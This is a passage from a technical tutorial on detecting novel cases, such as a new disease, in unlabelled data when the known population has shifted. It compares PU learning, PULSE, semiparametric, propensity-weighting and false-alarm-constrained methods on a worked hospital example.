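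Detectors can make the opposite mistake and miss novel cases in a familiar setting. *Robustness to Spurious Correlations Improves Semantic Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Zhang and Ranganath, 2023) studies a classifier that distinguishes waterbirds from land birds. Most waterbirds in its training data appear in front of water, so the classifier learns to rely partly on the water and may confidently label a boat on a lake as a waterbird. Extending earlier work by Ming, Yin and Li, the paper finds that scores generally detect new objects less well in familiar settings than in new ones. Confidence performs worse as the link between setting and label in the training data gets stronger. Distance is less affected by the strength of this link, but it often performs poorly anyway because the features still describe the setting.

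Zhang and Ranganath reduced the problem by reweighting training images so that the setting no longer predicted the label. In one comparison this raised the AUROC from 0.82 to 0.87, but the engineer has to know which aspect of the setting is misleading. In a hospital, patients with a new disease pass through the same wards and scanners as everyone else, so they are usually novel cases in a familiar setting. If the hospital also buys a new scanner, the detector may flag patients with known diseases as novel and still miss those with the new one.

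Some researchers don't regard every flag on a known case as a mistake. *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection* (2026) points out that an artefact can make a medical image unfit for the model, in which case the right response is to flag the image and discard the prediction. This is a good reason to use anomaly scores to decide when to trust a model, but it doesn't help with finding a new group, because a flag could mean either a new disease or a bad image.

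A score can also adapt to the target data as they arrive. Lee, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Tracking the Discriminative Axis*, found that scores based on training statistics fall to an AUROC of about 0.5 when both known and novel images are corrupted. Their method keeps two running averages of the features, one for records it currently classifies as known and one for those it classifies as novel, and scores each record by its distance from both. On the main image benchmark, it raised the AUROC under corruption by at least 9 points. But in the main tests, half of the images in each batch were novel, and the same corruption affected known and novel images. When only 5% are novel and the known groups have changed in size, as in the running example, the two averages could end up tracking A and B instead of known and novel records.

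### A threshold that guarantees a detection rate

Engineers often choose a threshold that flags, say, 1% of the source data. This limits false alarms if the known population is stable, but it doesn't show how many novel cases the detector misses. *PAC Guarantees and Effective Algorithms for Detecting Novel Categories* (Liu, Garrepalli and colleagues, 2022) uses unlabelled target data to limit the misses instead.

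Their method starts with any anomaly score for which higher means more unusual. Let $F_S(t)$ be the fraction of source records that score at most $t$, and define $F_T$, $F_K$ and $F_N$ in the same way for the target, its known part and the novel group. Since the target is a mixture, so are its scores:

$$F_T(t) = (1-\alpha)F_K(t) + \alpha F_N(t).$$

Nobody can measure $F_K$ directly, but without background shift it equals $F_S$. Substituting $F_S$ and solving for the novel group gives

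$$\hat F_N(t) = \frac{F_T(t) - (1-\alpha)F_S(t)}{\alpha}.$$

Every term on the right except $\alpha$ can be obtained by counting. If the detector flags scores above $t$, then $\hat F_N(t)$ estimates the fraction of the novel group that it misses. To catch 95% of the group, Liu and colleagues use the highest threshold at which this estimate is at most $q = 0.05$. A lower threshold would also meet this target, but with more false alarms.

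With finite samples, the estimate contains errors, and dividing by $\alpha$ magnifies them. Liu and colleagues prove that the detector catches at least a fraction $1-q-\varepsilon$ of the novel group, with probability at least $1-\delta$, if the source and target samples each contain $n$ records and

$$n > \frac12 \ln\!\left(\frac{2}{1-\sqrt{1-\delta}}\right)\left(\frac{2-\alpha}{\alpha\,\varepsilon}\right)^2.$$

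For a novel share of 5%, with $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ also at 0.05, the formula requires about 1.3 million records in each sample. With 10,000 records in each, $\varepsilon$ is about 0.58, so with a target detection rate of 95%, the guaranteed rate is only 37%. Liu and colleagues found that the method needs less data in practice than the formula requires, but in their simulations the detection rate often fell short of the target when the sample and the novel share were small.

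The guarantee doesn't limit false alarms, which depend on how well the score separates novel cases from known ones. On six benchmark datasets, the method flagged between 0.06% and 85% of known cases when set to catch 95% of novel ones.

The hospital also needs a value for $\alpha$. An upper bound $\alpha'$ is enough if the target scores tend to be higher than the source scores, or more exactly if $F_T(t) \le F_S(t)$ at every threshold. Rewriting the estimate shows why:

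$$\hat F_N(t) = F_S(t) - \frac{F_S(t) - F_T(t)}{\alpha'}.$$

Raising $\alpha'$ shrinks the subtracted term and increases the estimated miss rate, so the method sets a lower threshold and catches at least as many novel cases. But in the benchmark tests, overstating $\alpha$ by one percentage point or less raised the false-alarm rate by up to 25 points and the detection rate by at most 5.

Blanchard and colleagues prove that, when the inputs can take infinitely many values, no method can use the data alone to compute a useful upper bound on $\alpha$ that is valid for all distributions, even without background shift. A novel group can always be so similar to the known cases that a finite sample doesn't reveal it. The bound has to come from another source, such as a doctor who examines a sample of the target patients.

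Background shift adds an error that no amount of data removes. If $F_K$ differs from $F_S$, the estimate converges to

$$\hat F_N(t) = F_N(t) + \frac{1-\alpha}{\alpha}\,\bigl(F_K(t) - F_S(t)\bigr).$$

At a novel share of 5%, the multiplier is 19, so a one-percentage-point difference between the known cases and the source becomes a 19-point error in the estimated miss rate.

In the running example, the false alarms of the detector described earlier all fall in B and rise from 1% of the source to 3.5% of the known target cases. If half of the novel group also scores above its threshold, the detector flags about 332 known and 250 novel records, or 582 in all. The method allows for only 95 false alarms, 1% of the 9,500 known cases, and counts the other 487 flags as novel. It therefore estimates that the threshold catches more than 97% of the 500 novel records, when it catches 50%. Since the method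 takes the highest threshold that appears good enough, the one it chooses will catch at most half of the group.

The error has the opposite sign if the flagged source records belong to A, the group that shrank. There are then fewer false alarms than the method assumes, so it overestimates the miss rate and lowers the threshold. It catches the guaranteed share of the novel group but flags more known cases than necessary.

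Overstating $\alpha$ gives some protection. With $\alpha' = 0.10$ in place of 0.05, the threshold in the example would appear to miss 51% of the group, and the method would reject it. But to choose a safe margin, the hospital would have to know how far the known population had shifted, and the method assumes that it has not shifted.

### Learning the score from the target data

A domain classifier estimates $g(x)$, the probability that a record with measurements $x$ came from the source rather than the target. To train it, engineers pool the two samples and label each record by its origin. Records with a low $g(x)$ are candidates for novelty.

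At first sight the labels seem too crude, since 95% of the target records in the running example are known cases. Elkan and Noto (2008), in *Learning Classifiers from Only Positive and Unlabeled Data*, show why the approach can work anyway. Their setting is positive-unlabelled learning. For novelty detection, the labelled class is the known cases, and the source records are its examples. Let $s=1$ mean that a record comes from the source and $y=1$ that it is a known case. They assume that the labelled examples are "selected completely at random":

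$$P(s=1 \mid x, y=1) = P(s=1 \mid y=1) = c.$$

Every known case in the pool must have the same chance $c$ of being a source record, whatever its measurements. In monitoring, this amounts to $P_K = P_S$. Novel records never come from the source, so a record can be a source record only if it is known, and therefore

$$g(x) = c \cdot P(y=1 \mid x), \qquad\text{so}\qquad P(y=1 \mid x) = \frac{g(x)}{c}.$$

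Dividing by a constant doesn't change the order of the records, so the domain classifier ranks them by their probability of being known, even without labels showing which target records are novel.

Elkan and Noto tested the idea on protein records, using 2,453 labelled examples of the proteins they wanted and 4,906 unlabelled records, 348 of which were also of that kind. A classifier trained only to separate labelled from unlabelled records had an AUROC of 0.9895, compared with 0.9912 for one trained on the true classes.

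Blanchard and colleagues reach the same ranking through the density ratio, which measures how much more likely an input is in the target than in the source. Without background shift,

$$\frac{p_T(x)}{p_S(x)} = (1-\alpha) + \alpha\,\frac{p_N(x)}{p_S(x)}.$$

Unlike anomaly scores, the left side rises and falls with the ratio of novel to source density. Among detectors with a given source false-alarm rate, the one that flags the most target records therefore also detects the most novel ones. This is harder to exploit when the novel group is small. When $\alpha$ is 5%, a detector whose target flag rate is one percentage point below the best possible has a detection rate 20 points below the best.

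Engineers often estimate $\alpha$ to turn the ranking into yes-or-no decisions. Elkan and Noto estimate $c$ by averaging $g(x)$ over held-out source records, which assumes that no novel case looks like a source record. The share of known cases then follows from $c$. They note that this share is not identifiable in general when the two samples are collected separately, as in monitoring, so a further condition such as irreducibility is needed.

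Blanchard and colleagues instead apply the dilution formula to the records that a detector leaves unflagged. Without background shift, this gives

$$\alpha \ge \frac{a(h) - \beta(h)}{1-\beta(h)}.$$

Each detector gives a lower bound on the novel share, and under irreducibility the best of these bounds approaches $\alpha$. Liu and colleagues compared nine estimators, including one based on this bound. In their simulations, all but one moved towards the true share as the samples grew, though some tended to be too high and others too low. The researchers recommend computing three different estimates and checking whether they agree. Under background shift, however, estimates can agree because they share the same error.

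### When group B grows

Applying the domain classifier to the running example, with 10,000 source records and 10,000 target records, gives the following values if the classifier is exact:

| Group | Target-to-source density ratio | $g(x)$, probability of being a source record | Elkan and Noto's probability of being known |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.36 | 0.74 | 1.16 |
| B | 3.3 | 0.23 | 0.36 |
| Novel | infinite | 0 | 0 |

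The last column divides $g(x)$ by its average over the source records, 0.64. Group A's probability is above 1, which is impossible and shows that the assumption has failed. Group B is entirely known, but the method gives its records only a 36% chance of being known. The estimated novel share is 43%. Blanchard and colleagues' bound is even less accurate, at the 64% calculated earlier.

A natural rule flags every record whose density ratio exceeds 1, meaning that its kind is more common in the target than in the source. It flags all 6,650 records from B and the 500 novel ones, which together make up 71.5% of the target. Only 7% of the flagged records are novel.

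The ratios still rank the novel group first, because its ratio is infinite (the source contains nothing like it) while B's is only 3.3. A threshold just above 3.3 would flag the 500 novel records and nothing else. Exact ratios rank every novel case first whenever support overlap and separability hold, because the ratio is then finite for known cases and infinite for novel ones.

A little overlap between the novel group and the source can cause some novel patients to rank below known ones. Suppose some novel patients look like certain patients in A. Without background shift, they would rank above ordinary known cases if their appearance was more common in the novel group than in the source. With the shift, they rank above B only if their appearance is more than about 59 times as common in the novel group as in the source.

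Even with perfect separability, a classifier has to learn the ratios, and training does little to make the highest ones accurate. Training usually minimizes the log loss, which penalizes a classifier for giving low probability to a record's true origin. In the running example, about 96% of the possible reduction in log loss comes from separating A from everything else, and 4% from separating the novel group from B. A classifier that is too simple to do both will mainly separate A.

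Wald and Saria illustrate this with two clusters of known cases and one novel cluster. A straight line could have separated the novel cluster from the other two. But when they trained a domain classifier by logistic regression, which also draws a straight line, it mostly separated the two known clusters, because their proportions had changed. The novel cases weren't the farthest from that line, so no threshold could have isolated them.

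A more flexible classifier could represent all three ratios, but it has to estimate them from a finite sample. Suppose it effectively divides the inputs into small regions and compares the counts in each. A region that contains five pooled records from B has a 27% chance of containing no source records, which would make its estimated ratio infinite, like the novel group's. Without background shift, the chance would be about 3%. Larger regions are less likely to contain no source records, but more likely to mix novel records with known ones. Wald and Saria add that very large models are known to perform poorly on small subgroups, and the novel group is usually small.

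## Detectors that model how the known population changed

A domain classifier fails in the running example because the source has too many A records and too few B records to represent the known part of the target. If the hospital could work out the new proportions, it could resample the source to match them. The known population would then look fixed again, and the usual detectors would work. Several methods use this approach, but each depends on knowledge that can't be learned from unlabelled data.

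### PULSE: estimating the change from class labels

Garg and colleagues designed PULSE (Positive and Unlabeled learning post Label Shift Estimation) for label shift, so it needs a class label on every source record.

The obvious approach handles one known class at a time. Let $P_j$ be the distribution of known class $j$, and $\pi_j$ its share of the target. Then

$$P_T = \pi_j P_j + (1-\pi_j)R_j,$$

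where $R_j$ covers everything else, including the novel group. This is a PU problem, with the source records of class $j$ as the examples and the target as the unlabelled mixture. Solving it for each of the $k$ known classes gives all the $\pi_j$, and whatever remains is the novel share: $\alpha = 1-\sum_j \pi_j$.

PU estimators tend to overestimate $\pi_j$, and the errors add up across the known groups. In the running example, the true shares are 28.5% for A and 66.5% for B. If each estimate is 1.05 times the true share, they sum to 99.75%, leaving 0.25% for the novel group instead of 5%. On CIFAR-100, a set of photographs in 100 classes, this approach misjudged the novel share by 30 percentage points.

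PULSE therefore uses these estimates only to find the relative sizes of the known classes. It first trains an ordinary classifier on the source labels. For each class $j$, it looks for a threshold $c$ on the classifier's score for that class above which nearly all records belong to it. Let $q_j(c)$ be the fraction of class $j$'s source records that score above $c$, and $q_T(c)$ the fraction of target records that do. If no records from other classes score above $c$, then $q_T(c) = \pi_j\,q_j(c)$, where $\pi_j$ is class $j$'s share of the target records, and dividing $q_T(c)$ by $q_j(c)$ gives $\pi_j$.

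A higher threshold keeps out more records of other classes but leaves fewer records to count. PULSE balances the two by choosing the $c$ that minimizes

$$\frac{q_T(c)}{q_j(c)} + \frac{1+\gamma}{q_j(c)}\left(\sqrt{\frac{\ln(4/\delta)}{2n_T}}+\sqrt{\frac{\ln(4/\delta)}{2n_j}}\right),$$

where $n_T$ and $n_j$ are the numbers of target records and of source records from class $j$. The second term is a margin for sampling error. Garg and colleagues set $\gamma=0.01$ and $\delta=0.1$. With 10,000 target records, 2,000 source records from B, and half of B scoring above the threshold, the margin is almost 9 percentage points. That is a cautious allowance, but it is larger than the whole novel group.

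PULSE then rescales the estimates to add up to 1. Errors that inflate every class by the same factor cancel, so the inflated estimates above still give the correct 30% for A and 70% for B. Resampling the source in these proportions means drawing A records 0.375 times as often as before and B records 3.5 times as often. A then makes up 30% of the resampled source and 28.5% of the target, and B makes up 70% and 66.5%. The target-to-source ratio is 0.95 for both, so only the novel group is more common in the target than in the resampled source.

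PULSE can now train a domain classifier to tell the resampled source from the target. A large network might memorize which known records came from the target and classify them as novel. To prevent this, PULSE alternates between two steps. First, it estimates $\alpha$ with the threshold method. Then it sets aside the fraction $1-\alpha$ of target records that the classifier scores as least likely to be novel, and trains on the rest as examples of novelty. With a correct estimate in the running example, it would set aside 9,500 records and train on 500.

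The main guarantee concerns the class shares. Suppose every known class has a threshold that only its own members exceed, which is roughly strong positivity applied to the classifier's scores. Then, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the errors in the estimated shares add up to at most a constant times

$$\sqrt{\frac{k^3\ln(4k/\delta)}{n_S}}+\sqrt{\frac{k^2\ln(4k/\delta)}{n_T}}.$$

If members of other classes also exceed the threshold, an extra error remains however much data the hospital collects. Garg and colleagues prove much less about the detector itself. They show that training finds the right boundary when $\alpha$ is known, data are unlimited, the classifier is linear, and the two groups are halves of bell-shaped distributions with a gap between them.

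PULSE had the highest overall accuracy on all seven datasets tested, which included photographs, newsgroup posts, mouse cells and images of tumours. It also had the smallest error in the novel share on six. The exception was CIFAR-100, where a plain domain classifier had an error of 4.6 percentage points against PULSE's 7.8. The conditions were favourable because the researchers split each class at random between source and target, so label shift held exactly. The novel class was also large, between 22% and 64% of the target. PULSE's errors ranged from 0.8 to 7.8 points, which matters little at those sizes. If the true share were 5%, an error near the top of that range could hide the group or make it look more than twice its true size.

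### What happens when A and B are hidden

The running example has no group labels, so PULSE would treat the source as a single class. That class's share rescales to 100%, so resampling leaves the source unchanged.

The threshold step then has the same error as the dilution formula and estimates the novel share at 64%. PULSE would set aside the 36% of the target that looks most familiar, which is all the A records and about 700 from B. It would train on the rest as novel, although about 5,900 of those records are from B and only 500 are actually novel.

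Labelling patients by ward wouldn't help if every ward contained both A and B, because the mix within each ward could still change.

### A semiparametric model that allows overlap

Strong positivity excludes some ordinary cases, such as two classes with normal distributions, because every possible input can come from either class. *Semiparametric Learning from Open-Set Label Shift Data* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) keeps the label-shift assumption but replaces strong positivity with an assumption about the shapes of the class distributions.

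They pick one known class as a baseline, with density $f_0$. Every other class, including the novel one, must have a density of the form

$$f_k(x) = f_0(x)\,\exp\!\left(u_k + v_k^{\top}\phi(x)\right).$$

The user chooses the list of features $\phi(x)$, which can be the measurements themselves. The vector $v_k$ describes how class $k$ tilts away from the baseline, and the number $u_k$ makes its probabilities add up to 1. The model is semiparametric because the ratios between classes have a fixed form while $f_0$ can have any shape.

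This is enough to determine $\alpha$. Without such a model, one could relabel a tenth of all known target cases as novel without changing the target distribution. Under the model, the novel class must be a single tilted copy of $f_0$. Adding part of the known classes to it would produce a sum of several tilted copies, which is not itself a single tilted copy. The proof requires every class to have a different tilt and the novel share to be above zero.

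To fit the model, the method spreads the baseline's probability over all the observed records and looks for the weights, tilts and class shares that make the data most likely. It does this by repeating two steps:

- Using the current model, calculate each target record's probability of belonging to each class.
- Treat these probabilities as partial labels, refit the tilts by a form of logistic regression, and set each class's share to its average probability.

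The likelihood never falls from one round to the next, but the procedure can stop at a local maximum, so the researchers recommend several starting points. Their 95% confidence interval includes a value of $\alpha$ if fixing the share at that value lowers twice the maximum log-likelihood by no more than 3.84. They describe these intervals as the first statistically valid ones for class shares in this setting.

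The simulations had three known classes and one novel class, all normally distributed with equal spread. The novel class made up 40% of the 1,200 target records. The new model's estimate of that share was typically off by 4 percentage points, compared with about 10 for PULSE, and its 95% intervals contained the true class shares in 93% to 95% of runs. The simulated data fit the new model exactly and violate PULSE's assumptions.

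The real data described 2,000 mobile phones in four price ranges. The researchers made the most expensive range the novel class:

| Price range | True share of target | Semiparametric estimate (95% interval) | PULSE estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 20% | 20.7% (18.5–23.0%) | 11.2% |
| Second | 20% | 18.8% (16.6–21.0%) | 13.3% |
| Third | 20% | 19.1% (17.0–21.4%) | 36.8% |
| Highest (novel) | 40% | 41.4% (38.7–44.2%) | 38.8% |

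PULSE's estimate of the novel share was slightly closer, but its estimates of the known shares were far off. In a separate comparison, PULSE classified 79% of phones correctly and the semiparametric method classified 94.5% correctly. However, the three known ranges were equally common in both the source and the known target phones. The test therefore shows that the semiparametric method can separate overlapping classes in real data, but not that it can handle background shift there. The simulations did include a mild shift, in which the largest known class fell from a half to a third of the known cases.

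The user has to supply class labels and features $\phi$ for which the model holds, even for a class nobody has seen. If $\phi(x)$ is $x$ and the known classes are normally distributed with equal spread, the model fails for a new disease whose patients vary more than those in the known classes. Adding squared measurements to $\phi$ would fix this, but the hospital would have to suspect the problem beforehand.

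This method also fails when the known class contains hidden groups. If A and B are merged into one known class, the model has only one other class to account for everything that changed. Most of the surplus comes from B, so that class would probably describe B.

### Propensity weighting

Another approach describes the change record by record instead of class by class. It uses the propensity score, which is the chance that a positive case with given measurements carries a label. Bekker, Robberechts and Davis introduced this approach in 2019 for PU learning from biased examples. *Recovering the Propensity Score from Biased Positive Unlabeled Data* (Gerych, Hartvigsen and colleagues, 2022) gives an example of such bias from medical diagnosis: people with health insurance see doctors more, so they are more likely to appear among the diagnosed. In novelty detection, the positive cases are the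 known ones, and carrying a label means coming from the source.

Wald and Saria write the score as

$$e(x) = \frac{P_S(x)}{P_S(x)+P_K(x)},$$

which applies to a pool with equal numbers of source records and known target records. If the pool instead has equal numbers of source and target records, only a fraction $1-\alpha$ of the target half is known, so $(1-\alpha)P_K$ replaces $P_K$. In the running example, the score is then 0.74 for A and 0.23 for B.

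Suppose someone supplied these scores. Let $\ell(h(x),0)$ be the penalty that detector $h$ pays on record $x$ if the record is known, and $\ell(h(x),1)$ the penalty if it is novel. Training minimizes

$$\frac{1}{n_S}\sum_{x \in \text{source}}\left[\frac{1}{e(x)}\,\ell(h(x),0)-\left(\frac{1}{e(x)}-1\right)\ell(h(x),1)\right]+\frac{1}{n_T}\sum_{x \in \text{target}}\ell(h(x),1).$$

The last sum labels every target record novel, which is wrong for 95% of them. The source terms correct this. Each source record counts as $1/e(x)$ known records, standing in for itself and for the similar known records in the target. It also cancels $1/e(x)-1$ of the false novel labels. With 10,000 records from each dataset, the corrections work out exactly:

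| Group | Source records | Weight $1/e(x)$ | Total weight as known | Target records labelled novel | Labels cancelled | Weight left as novel |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8,000 | 1.36 | 10,850 | 2,850 | 2,850 | 0 |
| B | 2,000 | 4.33 | 8,650 | 6,650 | 6,650 | 0 |
| Novel | 0 | – | 0 | 500 | 0 | 500 |

This gives the same loss as if an expert had labelled every record in the pool. The hospital needs to know only the score at each record, not that A and B exist.

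Separability makes the score recoverable from a domain classifier's output $g(x)$. In general,

$$g(x) = e(x)\cdot P(\text{known}\mid x).$$

If known and novel records never share the same $x$, $P(\text{known}\mid x)$ is 1 for every known record, so the score equals $g(x)$. For novel records, $g(x)$ is 0 and the score is meaningless, but this doesn't affect the loss, which uses scores only at source records.

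When known and novel records overlap, the domain classifier gives only the product of two probabilities, the probability that a record is known and the probability that a known record comes from the source (the score). A value of 0.2 could mean that every such record is known and one in five comes from the source, or that 40% are known and half of those come from the source. Gerych and colleagues prove that an unrestricted score can't be recovered under irreducibility, or even when part of the input range contains only known cases. Bekker and colleagues' original method estimated the score and the classes together by maximizing the likelihood of the data. Gerych and colleagues point out that many wrong answers fit equally well, including a score of 1 everywhere, which would make every target record novel.

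A second approach to overlapping classes assumes that known records resembling novel ones are less likely to carry a label, that some region contains only known cases, and that the score has a simple functional form. The first assumption makes sense when a doctor is slow to diagnose ambiguous cases. It makes less sense for background shift, since a group can be scarce in the source without resembling the new disease.

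Even when separability holds, the hospital has to estimate the score accurately. Ranking records only requires the scores to be in the right order, but the weights depend on their actual values. If the estimate for B is 0.30 instead of 0.23, the source records cancel only about 4,670 of B's 6,650 false labels. The loss then treats nearly 2,000 B records as novel, four times the size of the real group.

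Such errors are hard to avoid when each record has many measurements. Records spread out as the number of measurements grows, so a typical target record has few source records nearby and the model must extrapolate. The problem is worst where the source is sparse, because $e(x)$ is small there and a slight error in it changes $1/e(x)$ a lot. Gerych and colleagues suggest estimating the score with either specialized density-ratio estimators or a flexible domain classifier. Wald and Saria note that the method has no finite-sample guarantees.

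In their experiments, Wald and Saria calibrated the domain classifier's scores before using them, adjusting them on held-out data to behave like real probabilities. This improved both the scores and the final detector. On intensive-care records, the weighted detector ranked novel cases better than the domain classifier that supplied its scores. But its performance was inconsistent. In the runs where another method did best, the weighted detector's average precision was about 84% of that method's. It still needed an estimate of $\alpha$ to set its threshold.

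Researchers are looking for ways to avoid relying on the score. In *Learning from biased positive-unlabeled data via threshold calibration*, Teisseyre, Martens, Bekker, Davis and colleagues (2025) propose a different assumption about how examples get their labels and show that it is more general than earlier ones. In monitoring, it would still be an assumption about how the known population may shift.

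### New work on learning from unlabelled data under shift

PU learning "under shift" can also mean detecting the shift itself. *From Local Geometry to Global Pseudo Labeling for Robust Positive Unlabeled Learning* presents S-PUNA, a method for finding altered images in an unlabelled pool. It needs a clean sample of ordinary images and a pretrained network to turn images into features. S-PUNA provisionally labels the unlabelled images closest to the clean sample as ordinary and the farthest as altered. It then works in rounds, adding to each set the images much nearer to it than to the other. It stops when the features of the altered set become less varied by one measure, which suggests that ordinary images are entering it. A classifier then learns from the provisional labels.

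S-PUNA's AUROC, averaged over several kinds of alteration to a standard image collection, was 0.98 when half of the pool was altered and 0.92 when only 5% was. The best competing PU method reached 0.85 at 5%. S-PUNA's decline is modest for such a rare group. However, the pools contained only familiar classes, and their unaltered images resembled the clean sample. A hospital could use S-PUNA to find images from a new scanner, but not to tell them apart from images of a new disease.

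Kumagai, Iwata and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Weighting for Unlabeled-unlabeled Learning under Distribution Shift*, allow every class to change in any way, in exchange for more information. In unlabelled-unlabelled learning, a classifier learns from two unlabelled samples that contain the same two classes in different, known proportions. Suppose two wards have the same mix of known patients, and the novel group makes up 5% of ward 1 and 20% of ward 2. Then

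$$P_N = \frac{0.95\,P_{\text{ward 2}} - 0.80\,P_{\text{ward 1}}}{0.15},$$

because the known patients cancel. This calculation uses no source data, so it doesn't matter how far the known population has moved since training.

The difficulty is that two recent samples may be small. Kumagai and colleagues add a larger pair of samples from before the shift and weight each old record by how much more likely it is, together with its class, under the new distribution than under the old. Such ratios can become enormous, so they use

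$$w_r(x,y) = \frac{p_T(x,y)}{r\,p_T(x,y)+(1-r)\,p_S(x,y)},$$

which never exceeds $1/r$. One network learns the weights and another the classifier, in alternation, and the two share a set of features. The loss contains subtracted terms, as in propensity weighting, and a flexible network can exploit these by driving its training loss below zero. An absolute-value correction penalizes it for doing so.

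The tests used three image collections and a diabetes survey, with 5,000 old records and between 100 and 300 new ones for training. The method was best, or statistically tied for best, in six of seven comparisons. Adding the weights to the procedure changed accuracy by only −0.3 to +2.9 percentage points.

Both classes in these tests existed before the shift. The method requires two old samples with different shares of the group, but a novel group's share is zero in every old sample. $p_S$ would also be zero in the weight for novel records. For a new disease, that leaves only the calculation with the two wards. To use it, the hospital must know the share of novel patients in each ward and have good reason to believe that the wards' other patients are alike. Doctors could estimate the shares by testing a random sample of patients from each ward, if they already have a test for the disease.

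## Flagging under a false-alarm limit

Correcting for background shift takes class labels, a model of each class or a score for every record. Wald and Saria propose a rule that needs none of these. Among detectors that flag at most a small fraction $\beta$ of the source data, choose the one that flags the most target data:

$$\max_{h \in \mathcal{H}}\; a(h) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \beta(h) \le \beta.$$

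Here $\mathcal{H}$ is the family of available detectors. A hospital can estimate both rates by counting flags. It only has to set the limit $\beta$, and doesn't need to know the novel share, the known groups or how their proportions changed.

In the running example, flagging all of group B would catch another 66.5% of the target, but also 20% of the source, which is far above any sensible limit. Flagging the novel group adds no false alarms, because the source has no such records. The rule therefore flags the novel group first, then as much of B as the limit allows.

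Blanchard and colleagues had analysed this rule for a known population that stays fixed. They proved that, for any family with a finite VC dimension, the chosen detector's detection rate approaches the best possible rate at that false-alarm limit. Wald and Saria had to show what the rule still guarantees when background shift causes extra flags on known cases.

### Two ROC curves that cross

An ROC curve can also show how well a classifier separates target data from source data, by plotting the target flag rate $a(h)$ against the source false-alarm rate $\beta(h)$ as the threshold varies. This curve requires no labels, unlike the curve for novel against known cases.

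Suppose that a simple model can learn only two rankings of the records in the running example. The first puts B and the novel group together at the top, ahead of A. The second puts the novel group at the top, ahead of A and B together. When a threshold falls within a set of tied records, the detector flags some of them at random. For a target of 10,000 records, this gives:

| Source false-alarm rate | First ranking: target records flagged | Of these, novel | Second ranking: target records flagged | Of these, novel |
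|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 358 | 25 | 595 | 500 |
| 2% | 715 | 50 | 690 | 500 |
| 20% | 7,150 | 500 | 2,400 | 500 |

The first ranking is a much better domain classifier, with an area under the curve of 0.76 compared with 0.53 for the second, because it uses the large change in the proportions of A and B. Ordinary training would therefore choose the first ranking. But the second flags 500 target records before its first source false alarm, and it flags more target records than the first until the false-alarm rate reaches about 1.9%. At a limit of 1%, the first ranking flags 358 target records and the second flags 595, so the rule selects the second, which finds the whole novel group.

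With a limit of 2%, the first ranking produces slightly more flags, so the rule would switch to it and find only 50 of the 500 novel records. When the available detectors are this crude, a small change in the limit can determine whether the method works.

The curves also crossed in Wald and Saria's example with two known clusters and one novel cluster. The domain classifier's curve was higher at most false-alarm rates, but a detector trained with the constrained rule did better at very low ones. They add that a larger background shift raises the domain classifier's curve further, so its overall score improves for a reason unrelated to novelty. When they removed the shift, the two curves coincided.

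The curves cross only because the models or the data are limited. Blanchard and colleagues use the Neyman–Pearson lemma, which implies that flagging records in order of their exact density ratio gives the highest possible $a(h)$ at every $\beta(h)$. Chaudhari and colleagues note that a domain classifier learns these ratios if it has unlimited data and a flexible enough family. The constrained rule then amounts to a domain classifier with its threshold set by $\beta$ instead of by an estimate of $\alpha$. In practice a model can't get every density ratio right, and the rule focuses the fit on the records that matter at low false-alarm rates.

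### Deriving the error bound

The derivation starts from the detector's error, as defined earlier:

$$R(h) = (1-\alpha)P_K(h) + \alpha\,(1-P_N(h)) = \alpha + (1-\alpha)P_K(h) - \alpha P_N(h).$$

Nobody can observe the detection rate $P_N(h)$, but the formula for the target flag rate gives

$$\alpha P_N(h) = a(h) - (1-\alpha)P_K(h).$$

Substituting this into the error gives

$$R(h) = \alpha - a(h) + 2(1-\alpha)P_K(h).$$

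This is still exact. The 2 appears because each flag on a known case both counts as a mistake and raises $a(h)$, as catching a novel case would.

The remaining unknown is $P_K(h)$, the fraction of known target cases that the detector flags. It equals the source false-alarm rate plus whatever the background shift added:

$$P_K(h) = \beta(h) + \bigl[P_K(h) - \beta(h)\bigr] \le \beta(h) + \tfrac12 d_{\beta(h)}.$$

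The inequality holds because the rare-event divergence is twice the largest such change among events this rare. Therefore

$$R(h) \le \alpha - a(h) + (1-\alpha)\bigl[2\beta(h) + d_{\beta(h)}\bigr].$$

The rule follows from this bound. The false-alarm limit caps $\beta(h)$, the scarcity-of-unicorns assumption caps the divergence, and $\alpha$ is fixed, so the only way left to lower the bound is to flag more of the target.

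### A 1% limit in the running example

Let the limit be 1%, and suppose the family is unrestricted, so a detector can flag any set of records. Flagging novel records doesn't count toward the limit. Flagging A up to the limit would add 0.36% of the target to the flagged set, while flagging B up to the limit adds 3.3%, because B has become more common. The rule therefore flags all 500 novel records and 5% of B, which is 1% of the source and about 332 target records. In total, it flags 832 records, or 8.3% of the target, and 60% of the flags are correct.

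The true error is 3.3%, since the detector misses nothing and wrongly flags 332 of 10,000 records. The bound gives the same number. The divergence at 1% is 0.05, as calculated earlier, so

$$0.05 - 0.08325 + 0.95\,(2 \times 0.01 + 0.05) = 0.03325.$$

The bound is exact here because the detector's false alarms fall on the very event that defines $d_\beta$, the one that grew most.

That agreement arises because maximizing flags steers the false-alarm allowance towards whichever known group grew most, which is where false alarms do the most harm. A detector that flagged the novel group but used its 1% allowance on A instead of B would wrongly flag only 36 target records, giving a precision of 93% and a true error of about 0.4%. The rule rejects this detector because it has only 536 flags instead of 832. Having fewer flags also makes its error bound worse, at 6.3%. Unlabelled data can't correct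 the choice, because they don't show whether the extra flags in B are known cases or another part of the novel group.

A lower limit reduces the damage:

| Limit $\beta$ | Known target records flagged | Share of flags that are right | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 100% | 0% |
| 0.1% | 33 | 94% | 0.3% |
| 1% | 332 | 60% | 3.3% |
| 5% | 1,662 | 23% | 16.6% |
| 20% | 6,650 | 7% | 66.5% |

Flagging nothing has an error of 5%, so when the limit is above about 1.5%, the rule makes more mistakes than flagging nothing would. A hospital might still prefer the rule, because it finds all 500 novel patients. At a limit of 20%, the rule flags all of B, as the domain classifier does with the natural threshold.

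Wald and Saria give two other forms of this bound. In their printed theorem, the last term is $(1-\alpha)[\beta(h) + d_{\beta(h)}]$, but the proof in their supplement ends with twice that amount. In the running example, the printed form gives 2.4%, which is less than the true error, so it can't be a valid upper bound. The form at the end of the proof gives 8.1%, which is valid but looser than necessary, because it doubles a divergence that already contains a factor of 2.

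The restriction to rare events makes a large difference. Older bounds for learning under distribution shift typically use the largest change in the probability of any event that a detector can flag, however common. In the running example, the largest change is B's rise from 20% to 70%. Doubling it gives a divergence of 1.0 instead of 0.05, which would raise the bound on the error to 94%.

### The guarantee for finite samples

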